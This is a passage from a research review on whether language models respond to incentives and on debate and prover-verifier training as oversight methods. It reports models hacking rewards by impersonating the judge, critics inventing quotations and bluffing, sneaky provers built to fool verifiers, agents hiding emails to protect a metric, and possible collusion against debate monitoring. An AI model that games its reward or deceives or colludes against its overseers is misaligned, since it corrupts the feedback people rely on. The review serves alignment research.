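A language model has no obvious use for money, so *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* offered seven models outcomes that they had ranked themselves. Each model first chose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them correctly predicted 94% of the others. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If an entry won, the sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking.

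Judges preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome in 51.2% of comparisons, with a 95% interval of 48.7 to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable gain. Larger differences in ranking didn't produce one, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote their essays.

Other changes to the prompt did affect the work, as the table shows. Ties are left out.

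| Prompt | Compared with | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to make an effort | Same prompt without the appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" at the task | "Skilled" at the task | 61.2% |
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% |

These comparisons make the result much stronger than that of Belotti and colleagues. The models wrote better when a prompt urged them to, and the judges noticed the improvement, but offering the models an outcome they preferred made no detectable difference.

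The models may not have believed the sponsor was real. A model that wanted a certain outcome but thought the competition was fictional would have no reason to work harder for it. But the models did worse work when the outcome was harmful, even though that sponsor was just as fictional. This could be a real response to the consequences, or a habit from being trained not to help with harmful projects.

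### Choosing a task and doing it well

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found that offering models money could change which tasks they chose without reliably changing how well they worked. They gave 1,305 tasks to five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. When the prompt promised $1,000 for completing a task, the models reported more motivation. When choosing between two tasks, they picked the rewarded one 81.1% of the time, compared with 50.0% when neither was rewarded. The share ranged from 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 95% for Mistral 7B.

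Such offers had mixed effects on the quality of the work, and these effects differed between models. Prompts that called a task futile or meaningless reliably made the work worse, but the futility prompt said there was no point in trying hard, which is close to an instruction not to try hard. GPT-4o graded all the work, including its own.

An agent that wanted money would pick the paid task, but a reader would also expect a character who had just received such an offer to pick it. The models also never had to do the task they chose, because the researchers stopped them before they began. Another result suggests that the models were imitating people. In four of the five models, the threat of losing money affected reported motivation, effort and performance more than the promise of gaining it did. People also tend to react more strongly to losses than to equal gains, whereas a player that simply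 maximised money would treat the two alike.

### A penalty that makes lying unprofitable

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six models in six games and changed which action was best in one of them. In that game, two copies of a model divide 100 tokens. Each has a private valuation and, after three rounds of discussion, states a valuation that may be false. The program then splits the tokens in proportion to the stated valuations. For example, a player with a true valuation of 10 whose opponent states 30 gets 25 tokens by being honest and 75 by claiming 90. The researchers set the penalty for a misstatement at 0, 80 or 250, and chose the highest value so that a player could not gain by lying.

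Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro almost stopped lying at the highest penalty. The sixth model, Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't reason before answering, barely changed. Across all the bargaining games, Llama lied less often than Claude (9.5% of the time versus 11.9%), so a low rate of lying is poor evidence that a model responds to the penalty for it.

The penalty may also have worked as a hint that lying was wrong, but the payoff better explains the models' response. Zaman and colleagues separately varied the instructions, from forbidding manipulation to allowing it, and this changed the rate of lying less than half as much as the penalty did. If the models had been responding only to disapproval, an explicit ban should have had a large effect too.

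Zaman and colleagues conclude more broadly that an incentive has an effect when it is built into the arithmetic of the task but not when a prompt merely states it. They measured how steeply behaviour changed as the incentive increased. The average slope was 0.250 in the bargaining game and 0.181 in a committee that rated candidates, but only 0.010 to 0.079 in the other four games. They also note that slope sizes are not directly comparable between games, which weakens this contrast.

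The distinction itself is also doubtful. The penalty in the bargaining game was as fictional as the other incentives, since no model ever lost anything. It differed from them because it changed which action was best. In three of the four games with small slopes, the incentive only multiplied a goal the agent already had. Like doubling a forecaster's penalty, this gives no reason to act differently.

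In the fourth game, the agent sorted a user's emails. According to the system prompt, messages on a certain topic counted against the agent's performance metric, which gave it a reason to hide them. The slope averaged 0.079 across the six models, but it was 0.203 for Gemini, 0.187 for Grok, and at most 0.042 for the other four. So at least two models changed their behaviour in response to an incentive that was only stated in the prompt.

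A model's behaviour in one game was also a poor predictor of its behaviour in another. When the instructions allowed manipulation, the model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least when selling products. The average rank correlation between the first five games was only 0.055, though correlations based on six models are very imprecise.

### Bets with invented money

In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had three models predict which of six other models would correctly answer each of 100 mathematics and logic questions. In half the runs, the predicting models only answered yes or no. In the other half, they started with a million units of an invented currency and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds. Todasco instructed them in the prompt to make their balance as large as possible.

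The models were right 81.5% of the time when they bet and 79.1% when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.089). In the first of four rounds, the bettors were less accurate, at 75.3% compared with 79.4%. By the last round, they had improved by 12.0 points and the others by 2.9.

The bettors may have learned only that two of the six models they were betting on were much weaker than the rest. Someone who always bet against those two and backed the other four would have been right 86% of the time without reading the questions. The bettors moved in this direction, predicting success for the two weak models 31% of the time, compared with 48% in the runs without betting. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the payoff, because the betting prompt called the bettor an "expert gambler" instead of a "careful forecaster", and the bettor saw its balance after each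 round.

The size of the bets is better evidence. The models were right on 98.8% of bets of at least 40,000, but on only 73.9% of bets of up to 1,000. They therefore risked more when they were more likely to be right, as a player who wanted a large balance would.

But they fell well short of maximising the expected balance. At even odds, a model would do that by staking the maximum on its surest predictions until the money ran out, which means about ten bets of 100,000 in the first round and, if those win, about twenty in the second. Nine runs would then contain roughly 270 such bets in the first two rounds, but the models made only 170 bets of 40,000 or more in all four rounds. The models may have been pursuing the money cautiously, since a gambler afraid of losing everything would also spread the risk. Or they may have used the stakes as a scale for expressing confidence, as Todasco recommends.

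### Auctions where the truth is the best bid

Auctions make it easier to compare a model's behaviour with the best strategy. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding exactly what the item is worth to her is a dominant strategy, because her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays. If she bids less, she may lose an item she could have bought for less than it is worth to her, and if she bids more, she may have to pay more than it is worth to her.

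Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 such auctions with each of two models. Llama 4 Scout bid its exact value of 90 every time. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B bid 90 only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that the guarantee of truthful bidding does not automatically apply to language models.

In the example, the other two bidders had values of 40 and 65. If they bid close to those values, any bid from 75 to 100 won the item at the same price, so the smaller model lost nothing by being inexact. The larger model's perfect record doesn't show that it was pursuing profit, because a model that always reports its value when asked for a number would bid 90 under any rule.

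Changing the rule can separate these explanations. In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid, so bidding the full value never earns a profit. Suppose there are three bidders, with values spread evenly from zero upwards, and two of them bid two-thirds of their values. A bid of *b* by the third beats each of them with a probability proportional to *b*, and beats both with a probability proportional to *b*². If the item is worth *v* to her, her expected profit is proportional to

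(*v* − *b*)*b*²,

which is highest at *b* = 2*v*/3. Bidding two-thirds of one's value is therefore an equilibrium. A bidder who responds to the payoff should bid the full value under one rule and two-thirds of it under the other.

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five models under both rules and always told them to maximise expected profit. The table shows how far bids were from the equilibrium bid on average, as a percentage of the average equilibrium bid. The figures for people were reconstructed from published summaries of laboratory experiments.

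| Bidder | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 8.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.2 | 54.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1 | 0.2 |

GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model among the five, bid almost exactly its value under one rule and two-thirds of its value under the other. So a frozen model adapted to a new payoff rule, as the test for an incentive effect requires.

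GPT-4o adapted much less. It usually bid too much in the first-price auction and too little in the second-price one. If all its errors had gone in their usual direction, its bids would have averaged about 85% of its value in the first-price auction, where the best bid is 67%, and about 91% in the second-price auction, where the best bid is 100%. A habit of bidding a little below value would explain most of this.

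### Finding the best move, wanting it and copying people

A model may bid badly because it can't work out the best bid or because it doesn't pursue the profit. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) kept the payoffs fixed and changed only how the prompt explained them. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B because these models still made enough mistakes to study. More capable models already bid nearly truthfully.

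In second-price auctions for items worth up to $49, bids were on average $3.20 away from the bidder's value. This error fell to $1.95 when the prompt added that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, not what it pays, and to $1.29 when the prompt described what would happen after a winning and a losing bid. After a correction for all twenty prompts the researchers tried, both improvements narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance. A prompt to think about the opponents raised the error from $3.16 to $3.93.

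The models also wrote a short plan before each bid. The most common plan was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense when the winner pays her own bid, but not in a second-price auction. So these models seem to have had the right goal but followed a rule of thumb that doesn't suit this kind of auction.

Zhu and colleagues found the same in a simulated school admissions system. Each student ranks four schools, and a rejected student moves to the next school on her list without losing priority there, so ranking honestly is a dominant strategy. The models initially put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order, but only 0.2% when the prompt explained that a rejection just redirects an application.

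Since better explanations alone can improve behaviour this much, untruthful bids don't show that a model is indifferent to profit. When behaviour changes after a prompt describes a new payoff, the change may come from the wording. In Yang and colleagues' market simulation, a reminder made sellers honest even when lying carried no penalty. GPT-5-mini's bids are hard to explain by wording, because they matched a precise calculation under both rules.

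Those bids show that the model could find the best move, but the prompt gave it the goal of maximising profit. Shah and colleagues didn't test whether it would seek profit without that instruction. A theorem about players who maximise their payoff assumes they have both the ability and the goal. The experiments with rewards for good work suggest that mentioning a payment is often not enough to give a model that goal.

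Imitation of people doesn't explain most of the bidding errors. In the second-price experiments with people that Shah and colleagues used, 67% of bids were above the bidder's value, 27% were equal to it and 6% were below. Of the model bids that missed by more than 2%, 81% of GPT-4o's and all of Gemini's were too low. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly bid too high, as people did. The models may instead have learned from the advice people give about auctions, which is often to bid less than the item is worth.

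### People under rules that reward the truth

The people in these auction experiments had a reason to care about the payoff, since the researchers paid them according to their profits, but most still bid too high. High stakes don't prevent such mistakes either. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Alex Rees-Jones of the system that assigns American medical graduates to hospitals. An honest ranking is the best strategy there too, but some applicants submitted rankings that conflicted with their own preferences.

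Explaining the incentives can even make people less truthful. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested a rule that economists often use to elicit probabilities, a version of the squared-error penalty in which a better forecast raises the forecaster's chance of winning a fixed prize. Telling participants about the incentives moved their reports further from the truth, typically towards the middle of the scale. When participants chose directly among the bets available under the rule, most did not choose the one that is best in theory.

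A calculation suggests why. Suppose the chance of the prize is 1 minus the squared error, and a forecaster believes that rain has probability 0.7. If she reports 0.7, her chance of winning is 91% if it rains and 51% if it doesn't, which averages 79%. If she reports 0.5, her chance is 75% either way. Reporting 0.5 therefore lowers her average chance by only 4 percentage points, and that chance no longer depends on the weather. If she sees these numbers, she may reasonably feel that 0.5 is safer. Without them, she has less reason to report anything but 0.7.

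This seems to contradict the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, in which explanations made models more truthful. But their most successful explanations gave the reason that telling the truth was safe, so the player had nothing to weigh up. A player given a table of chances has to work out which report is best, and can also see what makes the other reports attractive.

Some rules make the best choice easier to see. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises step by step and each bidder decides whether to stay in or leave. The payoffs are essentially those of a second-price auction. As long as the price is below her value, a bidder who stays in can still leave later without a loss, while leaving now earns nothing. This makes the auction obviously strategy-proof, which means that wherever a player could depart from the best strategy, the worst result of following it is at least as good as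 the best result of departing. In the reconstructions by Shah and colleagues, people's average deviation was 9.3% with sealed bids and 3.5% with the clock. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the clock also brought the average bids of all four models closer to their values.

Peer prediction can't be made obvious in this sense. Under the log-probability score, an honest judge loses points whenever the other judge disagrees, while one who lies can gain points by luck. Honesty is better only on average, and seeing this requires calculating with probabilities. The squared-error penalty has the same problem. If people misjudge auctions where telling the truth is always at least as good as lying, they will probably misjudge these rules more often.

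### What a guarantee is worth if players depart from it

The effect of such departures depends on the game. In a second-price auction with three bidders, someone who bids 9% below her value loses only about 2% of her expected profit if the others are truthful, and the item still usually goes to the person who values it most. In Albayaydh and Zhao's auctions, the guarantee of truthful bids failed for one of the two models, which almost never bid its exact value. The bidder with the highest value still won all 60 times, which is what the auction's designer wanted.

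Because a mistake lowers a player's payoff only slightly, players also have little incentive to avoid it. An auctioneer can accept that, because she mainly wants to sell the item to the right person. But peer prediction is meant to prevent false reports, so a false report is a failure even if it lowers the player's score only slightly. Prover-estimator debate is even more demanding, because its theorem allows only tiny shortfalls from the best payoff. Paid people don't come close to that precision even in a one-step auction.

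Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson propose that a rule should be incentive compatible in practice as well as in theory, which means testing it on the people who will use it. It makes sense to test models the same way, though the result may hold only for the model and wording tested. GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini behaved very differently under identical rules, and a sentence of explanation changed the older models' bids by more than a dollar.

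A developer could also try to supply the missing goal by telling a model to maximise its peer prediction score. GPT-5-mini's bids suggest that a reasoning model can follow such an instruction, at least in a simple game. But a developer who trusts a model to obey that instruction could tell it to be honest instead. The score gives the developer more reason to expect honesty only if the model obeys the instruction to maximise more reliably than the instruction to be honest, and none of these experiments compares the two. Telling a capable model to maximise its score also gives it a reason to look for strategies that score higher than honesty, such as approving long answers because the other judges approve them.

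## Debaters trained to win

Prompting a model to win does not change its weights. Irving and colleagues, however, originally proposed debate as a training method. Developers would train the debaters on the judge's verdicts, making whatever wins more likely in later debates.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning treats the verdict as a score. Suppose Alice writes four solutions to a problem, and the judge accepts them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. A typical algorithm compares each score with the average, 0.5, and adjusts the weights to make the first two solutions more likely and the last two less likely. If all four had scored 0.1, every score would have equalled the average, and the algorithm would have left the weights unchanged.

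In self-play, Alice and Bob are the same model with different prompts, so they improve together. Irving and colleagues favour self-play because it keeps the debaters about equally strong, and because a beginner only has to beat another beginner. Self-play had already produced superhuman Go programs, but they knew of no theory explaining why it should converge to optimal play. For example, honest debaters might forget how to catch lies. Training against a pool of opponents from earlier stages can help, though Irving and colleagues warn that it may not always work.

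In this design, each debater chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one. Training can therefore teach a model which answers win. If true answers win more often, the model will give more of them, whether or not it reasons about winning. This is a selection effect. The guarantee applies only if training ends near an equilibrium.

### Signs of an equilibrium

Higher accuracy doesn't show that training has approached an equilibrium, because a model can get better at mathematics through practice alone. A steady win rate doesn't show it either. Two programs that always play rock in rock-paper-scissors will draw every round, yet either could win every round by switching to paper.

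Buhl and colleagues suggest a better test, which is to freeze Alice, train Bob further, and then repeat this with the roles swapped. A small gain is convincing only if the extra training was good at finding better strategies.

A test that takes less compute is to play saved versions of the two debaters against each other. If later versions of Alice beat the same version of Bob more often, Alice is still improving. When neither debater improves any more, learning has stalled, but there may still be a better strategy that neither has tried.

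### Debaters that learned to quote

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first debate training that made a judge more accurate. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B and argued about short stories that the judge could see only in quotes. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned to give better-calibrated probabilities. At each turn, a debater wrote two speeches, and the debate continued from both. Training then made the model more likely to produce the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side.

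The model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants, who had no opponent. Training increased how often the judge sided with them from 36% of cases to about half, but did not make the judge more accurate.

After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the stories. The consultants tended to quote less, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speeches repeated their first. The debaters' win rates with the training judge correlated at 0.98 with their win rates under GPT-4o, a judge they had not trained with. For consultants, the correlation was 0.51. The debaters seem to have learned habits that work on judges in general, while the consultants partly learned the quirks of one judge.

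Refutation added little to the judge's accuracy, although the theory relies on it. The judge was right 77% of the time with debates, and 75% of the time when it read arguments from two consultants who had not seen each other's. It was just as accurate after single-round debates, in which neither debater could reply. The experimenters also assigned each debater's side, so training could teach the model how to argue but not which answer to give.

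### Training against a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from August 2026, is closer to the original proposal because Alice chooses her own answer. Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. Alice's accuracy started slightly below that and soon exceeded it.

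Alice writes a solution, Bob writes a critique, and the judge votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice earns the share of votes in her favour, and Bob earns the rest. In the baseline, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), Alice earns the judge's votes without a critic. In a third version, a program rewards her for matching the known answer, which shows roughly how much she could have learned from a perfect reward.

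| Source of Alice's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on known answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is really higher than the baseline's, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

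In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising after her accuracy peaked and began to fall. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit errors in its reward. With debate, her accuracy stayed near its peak. This difference is the more important one because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't see when accuracy peaks, and so can't stop training at that point.

Kenton and colleagues tracked hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Its numerator is a determinant like the one in Kong's peer prediction score, and its denominator rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1. Suppose 70% of Alice's solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 98% of the correct ones and 90% of the incorrect ones. The judge is right 72% of the time, but only because most of the solutions are correct. Alice's average reward is 0.96, but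 the coefficient is 0.18. The coefficient fell steadily in the baseline but remained stable for much longer in debate.

In the baseline, Alice learned crude tricks, adding comments in which she impersonated the judge or Bob. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debate, Alice did not develop these tricks, though she still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

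Debate also trained Alice more slowly. The learning rate was a quarter of the baseline's, and only half of each batch trained her to solve problems. Some of the delay in hacking may have come from this slower training. A baseline with the same learning rate could test that. Slower training less obviously explains the higher peak.

### How close training came to an equilibrium

Kenton and colleagues also played the debaters against opponents from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. Alice kept improving until about 40% of the way through and Bob until about 25%, with no clear sign of cycling. Alice's accuracy levelled off at about the same time as her win rate.

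This is evidence that learning stalled, but all the opponents came from the same run, so a better strategy could still exist. A further experiment suggests that Bob could learn to recognise errors but had trouble using that ability to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and trained Bob with the true answers. He learned to classify her solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or too hard to change.

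The payoff shaped behaviour strongly enough to override the prompts. Bob's usual prompt told him to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often did so, but later he rarely conceded. A different prompt, which told him to give the strongest evidence against Alice, eventually produced the same behaviour. In another test, the prompt told Alice to give wrong answers. She complied at first, and once wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could read it. By the end she ignored the instruction, and her peak accuracy was close to her peak with the normal prompt.

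Neither result shows that Alice or Bob had adopted winning as a goal. Training could have produced the same behaviour by strengthening habits of solving problems and finding fault. Telling the trained debaters about a new scoring rule could help distinguish a goal from a habit.

### Critics that exploit the judge

The result depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. Without a limit, they grew much longer and he won on almost all problems, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed, so they penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think debate training will probably produce a critic that exploits the judge unless developers restrict the players.

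The limits didn't make Bob honest. He pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also raised trivial objections to the wording of problems, used bold type and capital letters, and insisted that the judge must reject the solution. When the experimenters weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and keeping its replies under fifty words, Bob often invented quotations or falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question.

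Kenton and colleagues accept that Bob may lie. They compare him to a defence attorney who makes the strongest case available whether or not the client is guilty. They care only about Alice's first answer, and Bob's job is to make her reward accurate. The word limit may also prevent him from explaining a subtle error.

Irving and colleagues' analysis of short debates helps explain why exploitation is hard to avoid. In a debate with one move each, Alice can be sure of winning only if she has a solution that the judge would accept after every possible reply. If every solution has some reply that would turn the judge against it, Bob can always win, and Alice gains nothing by being right. Bluffing with such a reply is optimal play for Bob, so getting closer to the equilibrium would make the problem worse. The word limit works because it changes the game by removing some of Bob's replies.

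Moving second also helps Bob, because he can adapt his critique to what Alice has written. With the weakened judge, letting Alice reply to the critique kept the judge's verdicts more reliable and made her solutions more accurate. Accuracy nearly returned to its level in debates with the normal judge and no reply. In preliminary experiments with the normal judge, a reply gave no advantage. Alice also began using capital letters and accusations, so her replies were not good examples of honest argument.

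Debaters can also learn to exploit the judge while accuracy rises. Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment in which a Qwen3-30B model trained with a weaker judge on an easier set of mathematics problems. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

Suppose half of the solutions are correct, and the judge at first accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the incorrect ones. After the critic learns to bluff, these rates fall to 30% and 10%, and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth falls from 0.61 to 0.25. But a correct solution still earns three times as much reward on average as an incorrect one, so training still favours correct solutions. It stops favouring them only when the critic wins so often that correct and incorrect solutions earn almost the same reward.

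The Qwen model's ability before training may have encouraged bluffing, because a critic that mostly sees correct solutions has few real errors to find. Kenton and colleagues say the model had already largely mastered the problems, both as a solver and as a critic, and they think this is why the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Carro and colleagues consider debate training promising but say preventing exploitation of the judge is still an open problem.

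### Whether the critic needs training

Kenton and colleagues also tried frozen critics in preliminary experiments, but Alice did no better with them than with no critic. They conclude that training Bob alongside her is essential. Arcadia Alignment, which used best-of-N selection instead of training, had found that an ordinary prompted critic was enough.

The two results are compatible if training finds tricks that best-of-N selection can't. Best-of-N searches each question separately, so it can't learn a trick on one question and use it on the next. Arcadia Alignment lists this as a limitation. Reinforcement learning can spread such a trick to every question, as when Alice began to impersonate the judge on almost all of them. A frozen critic can't adapt once she finds something it overlooks.

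Another result from Kenton and colleagues supports this explanation. When they used only a fifth of the training problems, a model trained on known answers did much worse on new problems than on training problems. The gap in reward between old and new problems grew much less for a model trained on the judge's votes. Tricks that work on a judge seem to transfer between problems more easily than mathematical skill does. However, the experiments with frozen critics were preliminary, and a stronger or more varied set might do better.

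### A prover that barely learned

Guan and Hou trained models to play a version of prover-estimator debate in *When Debate Fails* (2026). In this game, Alice divides a claim into subclaims and Bob states their probabilities. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and questions from QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages. Alice and Bob started from the same model but had separate weights. Stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge and decided each final subclaim by majority vote.

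After every round of debates, Bob trained on labels from the stronger models, with the squared-error penalty as his loss. Alice trained after every fifth round, using reinforcement learning. Her reward was higher when she found subclaims on which Bob's probabilities were wrong and when her argument led to a correct final answer. A further penalty discouraged her from moving far from the original model.

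With the 1-billion-parameter model, Bob's accuracy stayed close to 0.6, with no upward trend. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her divergence from the original model was almost flat. Guan and Hou remark that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. With the larger models, Bob's error still fluctuated heavily and Alice's reward remained near zero. In a sample transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and Bob gave all of them probabilities near 0.5.

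Guan and Hou call the failure structural, a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. But they also list small models, shallow debates and a lack of supervision for Alice's subclaims as limitations, and they describe her rewards as noisy. Training was also very short. The smallest model trained for at most 100 rounds, and Alice received an update every fifth round, so she had no more than 20 updates.

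Arnesen and colleagues also used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and questions from QuALITY, and their model clearly learned to win. But they first trained it on transcripts of debates by people and GPT-4, and then on about 15,000 pairs of speeches. Its task was also easier, since finding a persuasive quote takes less skill than dividing a claim into subclaims. Small models can therefore learn some debate games from gradient-based training, and Guan and Hou's failure may come from their particular set-up.

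The abstract makes the stronger claim that the agents "converge to degenerate strategies" which exploit the estimator or convey no information. This is hard to reconcile with a prover whose policy barely changed. If Alice's strategy was poor at the end, it probably started that way. Guan and Hou did not measure obfuscation, the problem the protocol was meant to solve.

The prover barely learned, so it can't test the theorem, which describes players close to their best payoffs. The players' objectives also differed from those in the theorem, where Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In the experiment, Bob minimised his own error against labels, so the game was not zero-sum. The experiment does test whether this particular training can produce the players the theorem requires, and it did not produce them. This is only weak evidence against one premise of a safety case based on debate, because the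 training was short and longer training might succeed.

Guan and Hou sensibly suggest checking that the final judgements are reliable, then training Bob until his probabilities are accurate, and only then training Alice against him. Until her reward had clearly risen, her honesty or dishonesty would not be evidence about the incentives.

### What the theorems rule out

A trained debate can fail in three main ways, which relate differently to the theorems. One is that the debaters fail to learn. The theorems rule this out by assumption, since they require players that come close to their best payoff or correctly follow a winning procedure. A developer can usually notice this failure because the rewards stay flat.

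A player that exploits the judge may still satisfy every condition the theorems place on players. The theorems exclude this failure by assuming that the judge decides well enough on the questions that reach it. Prover-estimator debate offers some further protection because Bob only states probabilities, so he cannot use capital letters or invented quotations. Alice could still word a subclaim in a misleading way. Kenton and colleagues' critic writes free text for a judge it can mislead, so no honesty theorem covers their game.

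Training could also settle on another equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player gets the same payoff in every Nash equilibrium, so a dishonest equilibrium can exist beside an honest one only if lying earns the same payoff as honesty. The prover-estimator theorem rules this out on nearly all questions, provided its conditions hold. But the theorem applies to players who can't gain much from any change of strategy. Training may stop before the players reach that point, and the rewards and the games between saved versions might not show it.

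Kenton and colleagues' debaters also shared one set of weights, so any update for one role could affect the other. In the theorems, each player can change its strategy while the other stays fixed. Separate weights would match this more closely, but would need twice the memory.

### Answers without a debate

Irving and colleagues write that after training, the agents need only state their answers, without debating. Kenton and colleagues likewise keep only Alice's first answer. Skipping the debate saves computation, but Alice then has no opponent, judge or reward, so she has only the disposition she acquired in training.

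If that disposition is a habit of solving problems carefully, it doesn't depend on whether anyone is checking. In this respect a habit is safer than a goal of winning, because a model that pursued the reward would have no reason to be honest once it realised there was no debate. During training, Alice's prompt warns her that Bob will look for any possible error. A useful experiment would test whether she is equally careful without the warning.

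The accuracy figures measure Alice's first answers on problems she had not seen in training, so they are direct evidence about this disposition. But those problems were of the same kind as the training problems, and the figures measure only her final answers, which she could have reached by faulty reasoning.

Bad habits also persist. The baseline's Alice would presumably keep impersonating the judge for users who have no judge. Debate prevented that habit, but it helps only with faults that Bob could find and get the judge to punish.

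Developers could also run some complete debates after training. Irving and colleagues mention that agents could simulate debates to strengthen their answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest occasional debates to catch undesirable behaviour, but warn that already misaligned models could collude, with Bob keeping quiet about Alice's lies. If collusion hasn't already taken hold, training discourages it, because Bob would get more reward for exposing her. Kenton and colleagues therefore recommend training models for debate before relying on debates to monitor them.

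## Training on prover-verifier and peer prediction payoffs

The judge in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics debates was frozen, so a trick that fooled it once could keep fooling it. Prover-verifier training is meant to prevent this by training the judge too.

### A helpful prover, a sneaky prover and a small verifier

The best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (July 2024), is now dated. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems that current models find easy. They wanted the prover's solutions to be legible, meaning clear and easy to check. The verifier was a much smaller model, pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute.

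Training ran in rounds of two steps:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the untrained prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns by reinforcement learning against the new verifier, which is now frozen. A prompt gives it one of two roles at random. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the sneaky role incorrect ones that the verifier scores highly.

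Both models return to their original weights at the start of every round. Tricks from earlier rounds carry over only as examples of wrong solutions for the next verifier.

In training, as in the theorem, the verifier commits first and the provers respond. The theorem's verifier accounts for every possible trick, but the trained verifier learns only from tricks earlier provers found.

The prover's reward also differs from the theorem's. A program subtracts the average verifier score of a batch from each solution's score. Any solution that falls below the average earns −1. A solution above the average earns its score if it suits the role, and loses that amount if it doesn't. Four solutions might earn:

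| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Incorrect | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Correct | −0.4 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | −0.8 | −1 | −1 |

The theorem assumes that a helpful prover always earns more for a correct solution than for an incorrect one. The reward in the table breaks this assumption, because the third solution is correct but earns less than the second. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that comes closer to the assumption, but training went worse. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions drifted into different styles, which let the verifier recognise the sneaky ones without checking the mathematics. A very small classifier could tell the two roles apart throughout training with that reward. With the reward in the table, it could tell them apart in the early rounds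 but did little better than chance in the last one.

### Effects on the verifier and on human checkers

With each round, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. The two roles shared one set of weights, which might have held the sneaky prover back, so Kirchner and colleagues also attacked the verifiers with new provers trained only to be sneaky. They trained these provers with three different rewards. After the initial round, a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size resisted all three attacks for up to 8,000 training steps. Two of the attacks worked on a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size until round 4.

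When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read.

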